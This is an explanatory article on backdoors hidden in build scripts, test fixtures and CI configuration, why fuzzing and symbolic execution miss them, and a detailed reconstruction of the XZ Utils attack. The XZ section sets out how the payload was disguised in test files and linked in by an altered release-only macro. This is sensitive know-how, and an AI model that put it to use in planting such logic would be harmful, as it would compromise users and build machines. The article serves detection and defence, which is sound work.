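# Malicious logic in build scripts, tests and configuration that fuzzing does not reach

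## How a code change becomes running software, and where fuzzing fits

A backdoor is hidden logic, planted on purpose, that gives someone access or an effect that a program's users did not agree to. People usually look for backdoors in the application code, which a compiler turns into the program. A repository, the shared store of a project's files and their history, also holds supporting files: scripts that compile the code, data for its tests, lists of outside packages to fetch, and settings for servers and editors. These files determine which code goes into the program, and several kinds run as programs themselves, but users rarely see them.

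*Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel's build system has more than 200,000 lines, and points out that an attacker can compromise a program written in C without changing any of the C code. This happened in 2024 to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, when altered build code extracted malicious code from test files and linked it into the project's library. Build code nevertheless gets much less scrutiny than application code. "Build scripts is where everyone has blind spots," a participant said at an industry meeting recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025).

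### The supporting files

| Type | What it is | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | Code that configures, compiles, links or packages the program | `hello_SOURCES = main.c` (build `hello` from this source file) |
| Test fixture | A data file that tests read, often binary and sometimes malformed on purpose | `2026-02-30` (an impossible date, which the program should reject) |
| Generated file | A file that a tool produces from other files | `CC = gcc` (a line that a script writes after finding the compiler) |
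| Dependency manifest | The file that lists outside packages to fetch | `"example-dates": "^2.1.0"` (version 2.1.0 or a compatible later one) |
| Lockfile | The manifest's companion, which fixes exact versions and hashes (fingerprints of the contents) | `"version": "2.1.3"` |
| CI workflow | The file that lists the commands a continuous integration (CI) server runs when code changes | `run: make check` (run the tests) |
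| Tool configuration | Settings for editors, code checkers and similar tools | `"editor.tabSize": 4` |

Build scripts and CI workflows consist of commands, while a test fixture is only data and is harmless until another file treats its contents as code. A manifest can hold data or commands. For example, the documentation for npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, includes a sample manifest whose install entries run a configure script and then a full compilation.

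### From commit to user

Suppose a contributor improves date handling in a small C library. They edit one C file and one line of a build script, and add a test fixture with some unusual dates.

The first machine to act on the change is usually a CI server. It reads the CI workflow, copies the changed repository onto a temporary machine (a runner) and runs the workflow's commands there. These commands normally run the contributor's version of the build script and tests, so the change can run code before anyone has approved it. The code's access depends on how the run began. On the hosting service GitHub, a proposal from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the repository) ordinarily starts a run with read-only permissions and no secrets. A push to the repository itself, or a proposal from one of its own branches, starts a run with more access. According to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, an attacker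 with code on such a runner could try to steal the repository's secrets or use the write permission of the job's access token. The token covers a single repository and expires when the job ends, but an automated attack needs only a fraction of a second.

Next the library has to fit the machine that builds it. In the build system popularised by GNU, a free-software project, a script named `configure` checks the machine for a compiler and other features, then writes Makefiles, which hold the rules for compilation. The 2012 manual for GNU's Automake tool traces the practice to 1991, when David MacKenzie got tired of adjusting Makefiles for 20 platforms. Developers generate most of these files because writing them by hand is burdensome. GNU's *Creating amhello* describes a demonstration project in which the developer writes five short files. One command then generates the configure script and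 three templates, which the script fills in. A single line in a hand-written file can therefore pass through two rounds of generation before it takes effect. The configure script runs with the permissions of the account that starts it, which may belong to a developer whose laptop holds many credentials, a CI runner, or a user who compiles the library at home.

If the library needs outside packages, a package manager reads the manifest and lockfile and fetches them. Some packages include install scripts, which npm ran automatically until recently. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced in July 2026 that, since version 12, npm runs these scripts only where the project has explicitly allowed them. The project's own manifest lists the allowed scripts, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), so a change to that one supporting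 file can re-enable a script.

Compilation follows the Makefile's rules, which specify the source files, the compiler options and the files that the linker joins into the finished program. The rules can also run any other command. In the comparable step for web projects, a bundler merges and rewrites the code for the browser. Each bundler plugin can read and modify all of the source code, according to *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* (2025).

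The tests then run the new program on the fixtures. According to Pappas and Gazzillo, developers expect the compile step to touch only source code and the test step to read only test files and the finished program. An ordinary build doesn't enforce this, so a compile rule can open a fixture as easily as a C file. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* records that builders rarely consider sandboxing one part of a build from another.

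To release the library, a maintainer or a CI job packs it into a release archive, the package that users download. The archive normally includes generated files, such as the configure script, so that users can build the library without the tools that produced them. An archive may therefore differ from the repository even when nobody has tampered with it. Uploading the archive requires a credential for publishing under the project's name, and a build script that runs in the same job as the upload may be able to read it.

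Finally, the user installs the library. To build it from the archive, the user runs the configure and compile steps again, this time on their own machine, and then a command that copies the results into system directories. Ordinary accounts usually cannot write there, so GNU's manual assumes that the user becomes root, the administrator account, for this command. The install rules in the build script then run with full control of the machine. Users of a Linux distribution skip all this because the distribution's servers have already done these steps.

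### Shipped harm and build-machine harm

Malicious logic in a supporting file can cause shipped harm, meaning that it puts code into the program that users run, as in XZ Utils. It can instead cause build-machine harm, meaning that it acts only on the machine where somebody develops, builds or installs the software and leaves the program clean.

Attacks that harm build machines usually steal credentials. GitHub's *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* describes recent npm attacks that use install scripts to take credentials immediately, "instead of waiting for code to be executed by the package at runtime". According to *The Developer Is the New Perimeter* (Trent, 2026), worms in the Shai-Hulud family search laptops and CI runners for GitHub and npm tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), browser credentials, and the configuration of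 AI coding tools. A thief with a publishing token can release a malicious version of another package, so an attack on one project's build machine often leads to malicious code in software that another project ships.

In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over a company's build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behavior to the product during each build. This was shipped harm because users received the altered product, even though the intrusion was on a build machine. A user who compiles from source and runs a malicious install rule suffers build-machine harm, since that user's computer is the build machine at that moment.

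A good enough examination of the product could in principle find harm that ships in it, because that harm leaves a trace there. But no examination of the product can find a script that copied a password and changed nothing else.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

Fuzzing means running a program on very many automatically varied inputs and watching for abnormal behavior. Suppose that the date library contains this function, which reads the letter M, a colon and a month number, and looks up how many days the month has:

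```c
int month_days(const unsigned char in[3]) {
    static const int days[13] =
        {0, 31, 28, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31, 31, 30, 31, 30, 31};
    if (in[0] != 'M') return -1;
    if (in[1] != ':') return -1;
    return days[in[2]];
}
```

The mistake is in the last line. The table has entries 0 to 12, but a byte can hold any value up to 255, and nothing rejects month 13.

Guessing three random bytes at a time would take about 69,000 attempts on average to expose this. A modern fuzzer needs fewer because it mutates existing inputs and keeps those that reach new code. If it starts from three zero bytes and each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, it takes about 768 attempts to put an M in the first byte (a one in three chance of picking that byte and one in 256 of picking that value). The program then passes its first test and executes a new line. Through coverage feedback,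 the fuzzer detects this, saves the input and continues mutating from it. The colon takes about another 768 attempts and a month above 12 about three more, for a total of roughly 1,540.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) formalizes the procedure. The next input is $x_{t+1} = R(x_t, G_t)$, where $R$ is the mutation rule, $x_t$ is the current input and $G_t$ is the fuzzer's accumulated state, which can include saved inputs and coverage. The program $f$ produces behavior $g_f(x)$ on input $x$, and $x$ counts as revealing a bug exactly when that behavior is in a set $B_f$ of abnormal behaviors.

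The rule that specifies that set is called the oracle. The simplest oracle flags any crash. But the faulty lookup might not crash the program, and might instead return whatever number lies next to the table in memory. Developers therefore compile the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it when it enters an invalid state, such as a read outside a table. Most fuzzers rely on sanitizers that detect memory errors but not logic errors, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on web browsers, points out. These sanitizers would miss a backdoor that opens a network connection in valid code, because it violates no memory rule.

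Other oracles can catch some backdoors. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) built Lily, a tool that records which types of request a program makes to the operating system. Lily raises an alarm when an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input. They planted one backdoor in each of 13 programs and ran Lily 20 times on each, for ten minutes per run. It raised the alarm in 233 of the 260 runs, or 90%, and in 0.2% of runs on harmless commits. The 90% estimates a detection probability, which is the chance that a given check reveals a malicious change of a given type if someone applies the check to it. All 13 backdoors were in application code, so the estimate applies only to changes of that type.

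Symbolic execution finds the same mistake without guessing. It treats the three bytes as unknowns, *a*, *b* and *c*, and works out the conditions they must meet on each path through the function. One path requires *a* ≠ M, another requires *a* = M and *b* ≠ colon, and the path to the lookup requires *a* = M and *b* = colon. On the path to the lookup, the tool uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to check whether *c* can exceed 12. The solver returns an example, such as M, colon, 13, so one query replaces about 1,540 runs.

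Both methods work on a program that has already been built. Fuzzing requires a fuzz target, a small entry program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test, and a fuzz build, a copy of the program compiled for fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, makes a fuzz build of each project once a day by default, using the project's repository and a build configuration that OSS-Fuzz stores separately. Users don't receive the fuzz build, and it may differ from the copy they install.

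### Why projects ration the costly checks

The example function has three paths. A program with 30 independent two-way branches in a row has up to 2³⁰, more than a billion, and symbolic execution may have to reason about a large share of them. Fuzzing, by contrast, may need exponentially more runs to find bugs deep in the code than bugs near the surface. Fuzzing every interface of a large codebase is infeasible, according to *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating the work. So fuzzing on each commit is brief, typically ten minutes, and leaves much of the testing for later. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the median bug in OSS-Fuzz went 324 days from introduction to fix, although developers typically fixed bugs within two days of detection.

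The remedy is to reserve the most intensive checks for the changes most likely to be malicious. If a project receives 1,000 changes a week, fuzzing each one for a full day on four processor cores takes 96,000 core-hours, while fuzzing only the 20 most suspicious takes 1,920. To choose them, the project needs a suspicion score, an estimate of how likely a change is to be malicious, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. Escalation means sending a high-scoring change to a more intensive check or to a human, instead of accepting it after the routine checks.

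Kato and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on 15 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Their model estimates whether a day's changes introduced a vulnerability and assigns extra fuzzing to the risky days. It ranks a day that introduced a vulnerability above a harmless one about 74% of the time. That is useful but far from reliable, because only 347 of the 15,210 days, or one in 44, introduced a vulnerability. In their simulation, setting the amount of extra fuzzing by the number of changed lines took 91.60 extra sessions for each vulnerability found, compared with 171.89 for a rule based on the median number of sessions that past vulnerabilities had needed.

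Those vulnerabilities were known security flaws, and the model is not designed to distinguish planted flaws from honest mistakes. Its features come from commits that modify C or C++ source files, so it does not cover changes made only to a build script or a test fixture.

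## What fuzzers and symbolic executors do not reach

A fuzzer can miss a backdoor for four reasons. The malicious file may lie outside the fuzz target. The fuzz build may lack code that the shipped build contains. The fuzzer may never produce the input that triggers the backdoor, or it may trigger the backdoor without the oracle detecting it.

A rough formula separates them. Suppose that a fuzzer tries $n$ inputs and that each has a chance $q$ of triggering the backdoor. The detection probability is then about

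$$p = c \cdot b \cdot \left[1-(1-q)^n\right] \cdot o$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the fuzz target exercises the malicious file and 0 if it doesn't, $b$ is 1 if the fuzz build contains the malicious code and 0 if it doesn't, and $o$ is the chance that the oracle flags the backdoor once triggered. Real fuzzers adapt to earlier results, so $q$ is not constant. But extra computing time mainly raises $n$, and if $c$ or $b$ is zero, $p$ stays zero however many inputs are run.

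### Outside the fuzz target

A fuzzer tests only the code that its target calls, and fuzz targets are deliberately small. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, the guide to a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compilers, recommends narrow targets, with a separate one for each data format.

A fuzz target for the date library would pass bytes to `month_days` and observe the result. It would not run the build script, the configure script or the CI workflow, which would all have finished before the fuzzer started. A test fixture might reach the fuzzer, because developers often use existing test files as starting inputs. But the program would only parse the fixture as a date, and nothing would run its contents as code.

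Fuzz targets can miss application code too. Kokkonis and colleagues, who built the Lily tool, examined 337 commits that changed code in 12 projects and found that the projects' own fuzz targets reached, on average, about 32% of the changed code. Some of the missed code was in components that nobody had prioritized for fuzzing, and some dated from when the targets were immature. With modern targets, coverage was typically almost complete. Lily caught a backdoor in the image library libpng in 16 of 20 runs on a recent commit, but in only 31 of 80 runs on packaged releases. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the older versions' early fuzz targets.

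More computing time does not help fuzzers reach this logic. For application code, somebody has to write a better fuzz target. Even a better target is poorly suited to build scripts, because a malicious script often does its damage on an ordinary run, so watching what the script does matters more than varying its inputs.

### Missing from the fuzz build

Developers make a fuzz build by recompiling the code with extra instructions that record coverage. They may also deliberately change the code's behavior, for example by turning off checksums that would reject nearly every mutated input. Serebryany (2016) documented a proposed build mode for fuzzing named `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`.

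Conversely, the shipped build can contain code that the fuzz build lacks. *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094* (Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the XZ Utils backdoor went only into certain Linux packages for one type of processor, built with a particular compiler and linker. A message archived by Openwall (2024) points out that a setting requested for OSS-Fuzz also kept the backdoor out of the fuzz builds. A fuzzer could have run on those builds for years without executing any of the malicious code. The remedy is to test a build that matches the shipped one.

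### A trigger that the fuzzer cannot find

Computing time matters once the malicious code is present and the fuzzer can reach it, but only up to a point. Suppose a backdoor opens when four bytes of the input equal a fixed value. Guessing all four together takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, can split the comparison into four one-byte comparisons, so that each correct byte shows up as new coverage. If each mutation sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value, a correct byte takes about 1,024 attempts and the whole value about 4,096. AFL++ can also record the value that the program compares with the input and copy it into the input.

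Neither technique works if the program stores only a cryptographic hash of the secret, because any change to the input scrambles the whole hash. After about 256 attempts the fuzzer may find an input whose hash has the right first byte. The next mutation changes that byte along with all the others, so the saved input is no better a starting point than any other. Matching all 32 bytes of a SHA-256 hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or more than 10⁶³ years at a million attempts a second.

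A short secret can be found by trying every possibility, though. A password of six lowercase letters has only 309 million possible values, and a program that tried them all at the same speed would finish in about five minutes.

An attacker can make a backdoor respond only to messages signed with a private key. The program contains only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. Someone who understands every line of the backdoor still can't trigger it without the private key, and a fuzzer would have to forge a signature by chance.

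For ordinary triggers, how much extra time helps depends on how hard the trigger is to find. When Kokkonis and colleagues extended Lily's runs from ten minutes to as much as an hour, the detection rate rose only slightly. They also note that a fuzzer's coverage reports show code it persistently fails to reach, so someone reading them may notice the code behind a cryptographic check.

### A trigger that fires without an alarm

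An oracle that checks only for crashes and memory errors reports nothing wrong when the fuzzer happens to supply a backdoor's secret password and the program grants access. Running the fuzzer longer does not solve this, so the project needs a different oracle, such as Lily's.

A backdoor could in theory escape Lily by making only the types of system call (request to the operating system) that the program normally makes together. Kokkonis and colleagues consider this hard to do reliably. Several of their test backdoors used call types already in the program and still did not reliably evade detection.

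An oracle of this kind also depends on an accurate record of what is normal. When the researchers added 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor to Lily's record, detection fell from 90% to 54% of runs on commits, and from 83% to 46% on releases. A stricter mode, which discards recorded inputs if the old and new versions respond to them with different types of call, restored the original rates. But it raised false alarms to about 3% on commits and 18% on releases, so it suits occasional audits better than daily use.

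### ROSA: fuzzing under favorable conditions

Fuzzing can work well when the backdoor is in the program under test and has no cryptographic trigger. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) combines AFL++ with an oracle that compares system calls between similar inputs. A login program should respond to all wrong passwords in much the same way, so a wrong password that makes it run a command as another user suggests a backdoor.

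The tool, also named ROSA, is not told which inputs ought to be alike. It infers this from the path that each one takes through the program, in two phases:

- In the first phase, which lasts one minute, ROSA fuzzes the program and saves inputs that take different paths.
- In the second, which lasts hours, it takes each new input that the fuzzer produces, finds the saved input with the most similar path, and compares the types of system call that the two cause. Any difference counts as a possible backdoor.

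ROSA measures how similar two inputs are by counting the jumps between code blocks that one input takes and the other doesn't. Suppose a tiny program has four possible jumps. A new input takes all four and makes the program call `read` and `open`. Saved input A takes jumps 1 and 3 and triggers only `open`, while saved input B takes only jump 2. The new input differs from A in two jumps and from B in three, so ROSA compares it with A, finds the extra `read` and reports it. A person then decides whether the call is innocent.

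With a longer first phase, ROSA records more normal behavior and raises fewer false alarms. But the fuzzer is also more likely to trigger the backdoor during that phase, and ROSA would then save the result as normal. The researchers tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes, and even with the worst setting, ROSA found the backdoor in 72% of runs.

The main test of ROSA used a new benchmark of 17 backdoors called ROSARUM. Seven are authentic: four from router software and three from attacks on the open-source projects PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The other ten are synthetic, and a researcher who had not worked on ROSA planted nine of them in programs from a standard fuzzing benchmark. ROSA ran ten times on each backdoor, for up to eight hours per run on eight processor cores. It ran ten more times on the backdoor in a Belkin router's web server, with starting inputs aimed at the part of the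 server that reads web addresses, for 180 runs in all.

ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of 180 runs (87%). In those runs, the first detection took about an hour and a half on average, though averages for individual programs ranged from 89 seconds to about five hours. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each. The oracle caught the backdoor whenever AFL++ triggered it, and all 24 failures were runs in which AFL++ never triggered it.

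The researchers also tried STRINGER, an older tool that examines a compiled program without running it and lists fixed pieces of text that might be part of a trigger. It found only 4 of the 17 backdoors, and left a person with 308 pieces of text to check on average. But it was about 1,900 times faster, and its four finds were all in programs where ROSA sometimes failed:

| Program with at least one failed ROSA run | Failed ROSA runs | STRINGER |
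|---|---|---|
| Belkin web server, standard starting inputs | 10 of 10 | Missed |
| Belkin web server, specialized starting inputs | 3 of 10 | Missed |
| ProFTPD | 4 of 10 | Found in 7 seconds |
| libsndfile | 3 of 10 | Found in 5 seconds |
| libpng | 2 of 10 | Found in 4 seconds |
| PHP web server | 1 of 10 | Found in 6 minutes |
| Lua | 1 of 10 | Missed |

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a plausible explanation is that a static search finds suspicious text just as easily behind a branch that the fuzzer rarely takes. A quick static search may therefore be worth running before a long fuzzing campaign, even though it misses most backdoors.

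Kokkonis and colleagues left the XZ backdoor out of the benchmark because it checks a signature against a public key stored in its code. Only the holder of the private key can trigger it, so a fuzzer would have to break the cryptography. Leaving it out is sensible in a benchmark meant to compare tools, since every fuzzer would score zero on it, but it limits what the 87% means. The researchers set $c$ and $b$ to 1 by planting each backdoor in the source of the program they fuzzed, and they excluded the known case in which $q$ is practically zero. For a malicious install script that steals a password, $c$ is 0, so ROSA's success rate does not apply.

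Later work has mostly reduced the computing time the method needs. In *Bringing automatic detection of backdoors to the CI pipeline*, a conference talk, Marcozzi and Kokkonis acknowledged that ROSA's false alarms and the amount of testing it needs make it hard to use on every change. Lily is meant to address this. A Lily run takes two-thirds of a core-hour (ten minutes on four cores), while a ROSA run takes up to 64 core-hours. On releases, Lily raised the alarm in 83% of 1,000 runs with a backdoor and 4.3% of 1,000 runs without one. It looks only for backdoors that a new version introduces, so Kokkonis and colleagues suggest auditing a project once with ROSA and using Lily from then on. Lily's results are not an independent check on ROSA's, because three of ROSA's four authors built Lily and tested it on 13 of the same 17 backdoors.

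### Why symbolic execution has the same gaps

Like fuzzing, symbolic execution analyzes a particular program, built in a particular way. It finds inputs by reasoning rather than guessing, but it can still miss hidden triggers that depend on a different build or on inputs that nobody chose to treat as unknown.

In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested three tools, KLEE, Angr and Triton, on 62 small programs written to find out where symbolic execution fails. Each program contains a logic bomb, which is code that runs only under a certain condition. In seven of them, the condition depended on something the tools did not treat as an unknown, such as the process ID, and all three tools failed on all seven. Malicious logic in a build script is even harder for these tools to find, because the script is not part of the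 program they analyze.

KLEE needs a program's source code, which a compiler converts to an intermediate form for KLEE to analyze. It therefore misses malicious code that a build script adds only when linking the shipped program. Angr and Triton can avoid this problem because they work on finished programs.

None of the tools triggered either of the two logic bombs that used cryptographic functions, and raising the time limit from 300 to 1,800 seconds didn't change any result in the benchmark. One of these two programs compares the SHA-1 hash of its input with a stored value. A symbolic executor has to turn the 80 rounds of SHA-1 into conditions on individual bits and use a solver to find an input that satisfies them. Each round mixes the bits further, until every bit of the result depends on practically every bit of the input. The solver therefore can't work out the input one part at a time,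 and a wrong guess is little help in choosing the next. The secret in this program is a single character, so a fuzzer could have found it within a few hundred attempts, but both methods fail when the secret is long and random.

Research on hash functions indicates how far off a solution is. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) reports inputs that produce chosen fingerprints in versions of SHA-256 cut down from the full 64 steps. The search took a median of 19.5 seconds on one processor core with 19 steps, but 191 hours on a ten-core machine with 20. These methods exploit the structure of SHA-256 in ways that a general solver doesn't. The solver record that Wain lists is 19 steps, on an easier version of the problem, and took 18.5 hours on 192 cores. Solvers have done better against older functions. *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via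 Cube-and-Conquer* (2022) describes successful attacks on 43 of the 48 steps of MD4. Published attacks on 47 steps of SHA-256 need about 2²⁵⁵·⁶ evaluations, hardly fewer than guessing would need.

Signatures pose the same obstacle in principle. To satisfy the condition "this signature is valid", the solver must forge a signature without the private key, and a signature scheme is secure only if nobody has a practical way to do that.

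Language models have greatly improved symbolic execution on other kinds of hard code. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) presents Gordian, which has a language model write helper code wherever the solver is likely to get stuck. Gordian triggered up to 50 of 53 logic bombs, compared with 21 for the best version of KLEE. In tests on larger programs, many of its gains came in the first fifth of a 36-hour limit, so they came more from the method than from the long running time. In one example, the program takes the sine and cosine of its input, and the helper code searches for an angle whose sine and cosine are as close as possible to the required values. This works because nearby angles have similar sines and cosines. A sound hash function produces unrelated outputs even for similar inputs, so this kind of search doesn't help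 find a long secret.

Finally, a tool that reaches a backdoor may not recognize it. The logic bombs in these benchmarks return a special value when they go off, so the researchers know when a tool has succeeded. Real backdoors give no such signal, so somebody has to specify what counts as a violation. FIRMALICE, a 2015 tool that Kokkonis and colleagues describe, requires an analyst to pick out an operation that only logged-in users should reach. It then uses symbolic execution to look for a way to reach that operation without logging in. This can expose a hidden password, but the analyst must first reverse-engineer the program to find the operation, and the method does not cover other types of backdoor.

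### Fuzzing the shipped program

Testers can skip the special fuzz build and fuzz the exact program that users install. ROSA does this by running the compiled program in an emulator, which is slower than an ordinary fuzz build. Half of its parallel fuzzers also track the code in external libraries.

Testing the shipped program avoids differences between the fuzz build and the shipped build. It also partly solves the problem of files outside the fuzz target. If a build script has taken malicious code from a test fixture and linked it into a library, that code is now in the program under test. The fuzzer still has to exercise that code under the conditions that activate it. The XZ backdoor was present only in some packages and became active only when the remote-login software OpenSSH used the library, so testing the compression tools alone would have missed it.

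The other two obstacles remain. The shipped program still checks the same signature, and its backdoor still runs quietly. If someone had fuzzed OpenSSH with the infected library on an affected system, the malicious code would have been present, but the fuzzer could not have made it accept a command.

Against build-machine harm the proposal achieves nothing. Imagine two builds of the date library. One uses a clean build script, and the other uses a script that also copies the project's publishing token and sends it to a thief. If the resulting programs are identical byte for byte, any test that examines only the program has the same chance of raising an alarm on either:

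$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{malicious script}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean script})$$

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 0.2% of clean builds would also flag 0.2% of the malicious ones by chance. Running the test for longer, or replacing the fuzzer with a perfect symbolic executor, would leave the two sides equal. Any evidence of the theft is in the script or in a record of what the build machine read and sent.

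## The XZ Utils backdoor: test files joined to the program by a build script

In February 2024, a maintainer of XZ Utils who used the name Jia Tan published a release that could give an attacker control of certain Linux servers. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in two test files. An altered build script extracted the code and linked it into liblzma, the project's compression library. Several distributions load liblzma into their remote-login server. None of the malicious code was in the C files that reviewers read and fuzzers compile.

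### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, sent a first patch in October 2021. The next year, several accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. The programmer Russ Cox judges in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) that the accounts were probably fakes created for that purpose. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could commit directly to the repository.

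*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructed the project's history from 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. It found that Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code, and gradually took over the CI setup, the build system, the releases and most contact with users. Only eight commits were malicious, all in 2024. A suspicion score that gave credit for a good record would probably have rated Jia Tan as safe.

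Przymus and Durieux warn that they studied a single case and that hindsight can make ordinary behavior look sinister. The project's security policy is an example. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Jia Tan edited the policy to limit the disclosure of vulnerabilities. Collin later published a commit-by-commit review of Jia Tan's work on the website of Tukaani, the group behind XZ. He writes that he had already asked for simpler issue templates and that simplifying the policy seemed reasonable too.

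### From test file to login server

The backdoor depended on GNU indirect functions (ifunc), which let a library contain several versions of a function and choose the fastest one for the user's processor. A small piece of code, the resolver, makes the choice while the program is starting. The program's table of function addresses is still writable then, so a malicious resolver can redirect calls to other functions. An account named Hans Jansen contributed ifunc support in June 2023, and Collin reworked part of it. Przymus and Durieux could not establish whether the contribution was genuine or part of the attack.

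The later stages are known in detail, mainly from Cox's line-by-line analysis, *The xz attack shell script* (2024).

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added several compressed files to the test directory, including one that was supposedly damaged and one that was supposedly large and valid. Together, these two files contained two scripts and a piece of compiled code, all disguised. Such files were normal for the project. A note in the directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of the files had been made by hand in a hex editor and had no better "source code", so a reviewer had nothing to compare the new files with.

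The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive contained an altered copy of a macro file used to generate the configure script. The standard version of this file comes from a GNU library, and XZ's archives normally include files of this kind that are missing from the repository. The altered copy had a higher version number and extra lines that searched the source files for a marker found only in the "damaged" fixture.

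When someone ran the configure script, the extra lines decoded the damaged test file into a short script and ran it. That script decoded a much longer one from the second test file. The longer script checked the type of machine and build, and stopped silently if either was unsuitable.

If the conditions were right, the long script edited the Makefile that configure had just generated for liblzma. It scattered new lines through the file and gave them names that resembled ordinary settings. These lines made the same script run again during compilation.

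On its second run, the script extracted an object file (compiled code ready for linking) of about 88 kilobytes from the second fixture. It sent an edited copy of one of liblzma's C files directly to the compiler and merged the result with the object file. The script left the C file on disk unchanged and deleted its temporary files afterwards.

Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify OpenSSH's server program, sshd, to notify systemd, the program that starts services on Linux. This change made sshd load systemd's library, which in turn loaded liblzma, a library that OpenSSH does not use itself. When sshd started, the altered resolver called the backdoor, which replaced the address of a function that sshd uses to check RSA signatures. The backdoor then examined each login attempt that used an RSA key. If the attempt carried the attacker's signature, the backdoor ran the attacker's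 command before the login was complete.

Version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, added a way to update the backdoor. The script now also looked for further scripts in any test file that contained new markers. No such file existed yet, but Jia Tan could have changed the backdoor's behavior later by adding one test file, without editing a build script again.

### What the routine checks looked at

| Stage | File type | Routine check that looked at it |
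|---|---|---|
| Disguised code enters the repository | Test fixtures | The project's tests decompressed the files |
| Altered macro enters the release | Build script, in the release archive only | The archive's signature was valid |
| Configure decodes and runs the scripts | Generated file | None recorded |
| A script edits the Makefile | Generated file | None recorded |
| The object file joins liblzma | Compiled file, created during the build | None recorded |
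| sshd loads liblzma | Shipped library | Valgrind, a memory checker, reported errors |

The signature was valid because Jia Tan had created and signed both archives, as Collin confirms in *xz backdoor*, his page of facts about the incident. A valid signature shows who made an archive and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the maker was honest.

According to Collin's review, the project's tests did read the two fixtures, because the test script selects files by a wildcard and adding a file to the directory also adds a decompression test for it. Andres Freund, the software developer who discovered the backdoor, had written in his public report that the project didn't use the files for any tests in version 5.6.0. Delalande (2024) quotes the report in full in a reply on the security mailing list oss-security. A check for fixtures that no test reads would be easy to automate, but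 it would not have flagged these two files.

One of the fixtures probably also reached the fuzzers. The OSS-Fuzz build script for XZ, by Google (2018), collects every test file whose name ends in `.xz` as a starting input. This includes the damaged fixture but not the large one, which ends in `.lzma`. The fuzzers would therefore have started from a file containing part of the attack, but would only have decompressed it.

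Jia Tan also added the macro file to the list of files that the version-control system Git ignores. *On the critical path to implant backdoors and the effectiveness of potential mitigation techniques* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) calls this an essential preparation, because it kept the file out of the repository. Collin considers the change correct in itself, since the standard build tools create that file along with several others that the project also ignores. A careful reviewer would therefore have had good reason to approve it.

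### Why the fuzz build did not contain the backdoor

The malicious script ran only if the altered macro started it, and it continued only if the build met a list of conditions. A comparison with Google's build files shows that the fuzz build failed on every row:

| What the backdoor needed | How OSS-Fuzz built XZ |
|---|---|
| The altered macro from the release archive | From the Git repository, which never contained it |
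| The gcc compiler | With clang, a different compiler |
| A shared library, which programs load when they start | As a static library, which the linker copies into the program |
| A Debian or RPM package build | As neither |
| ifunc support | Without ifunc, from July 2023 |

The entry for the source comes from Google's setup file, which copies the project from Git. The entry for the static library comes from an option in the build script. The entry for the compiler is inferred from the settings Google applies to all OSS-Fuzz projects, which include options that clang accepts and gcc does not.

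Android's source code contains an undated copy of the XZ build script. The copy lacks the ifunc setting, so other details of the script may also have differed in February 2024. But any one of the mismatches was enough to keep the backdoor out. In the earlier formula for detection probability, $b$ was zero, and it would have stayed zero even if OSS-Fuzz had left ifunc on.

Fuzzing the library as Debian shipped it, outside sshd, would not have activated the backdoor, but it might have revealed a problem by accident. Freund reported that the injected code caused Valgrind errors and crashes in some configurations because the program's memory was not laid out as the code required. A sanitizer might have caught the same fault.

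The project has since added more fuzzing through *CIFuzz*, a workflow by James and Collin that builds the fuzz targets under three sanitizers each time someone pushes a change to the main branch. This should find ordinary bugs sooner, but it also builds from the repository, so it would miss another macro that existed only in a release archive.

### The request to disable ifunc

On 7 July 2023, seven months before the attack, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to build XZ without ifunc, saying that ifunc did not work with the sanitizer for memory errors. Lins and colleagues report that a bot labels a request "ready to merge" if its author has contributed to the project before and is one of its listed contacts. Jia Tan had become a contact in March 2023, with Collin's approval, so the label was correct under the rules, and OSS-Fuzz quickly accepted the change. A Google engineer later explained that developers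 decide for themselves which parts of a project OSS-Fuzz tests. Anyone who gained a maintainer's trust could therefore reduce how much of that maintainer's project OSS-Fuzz tested.

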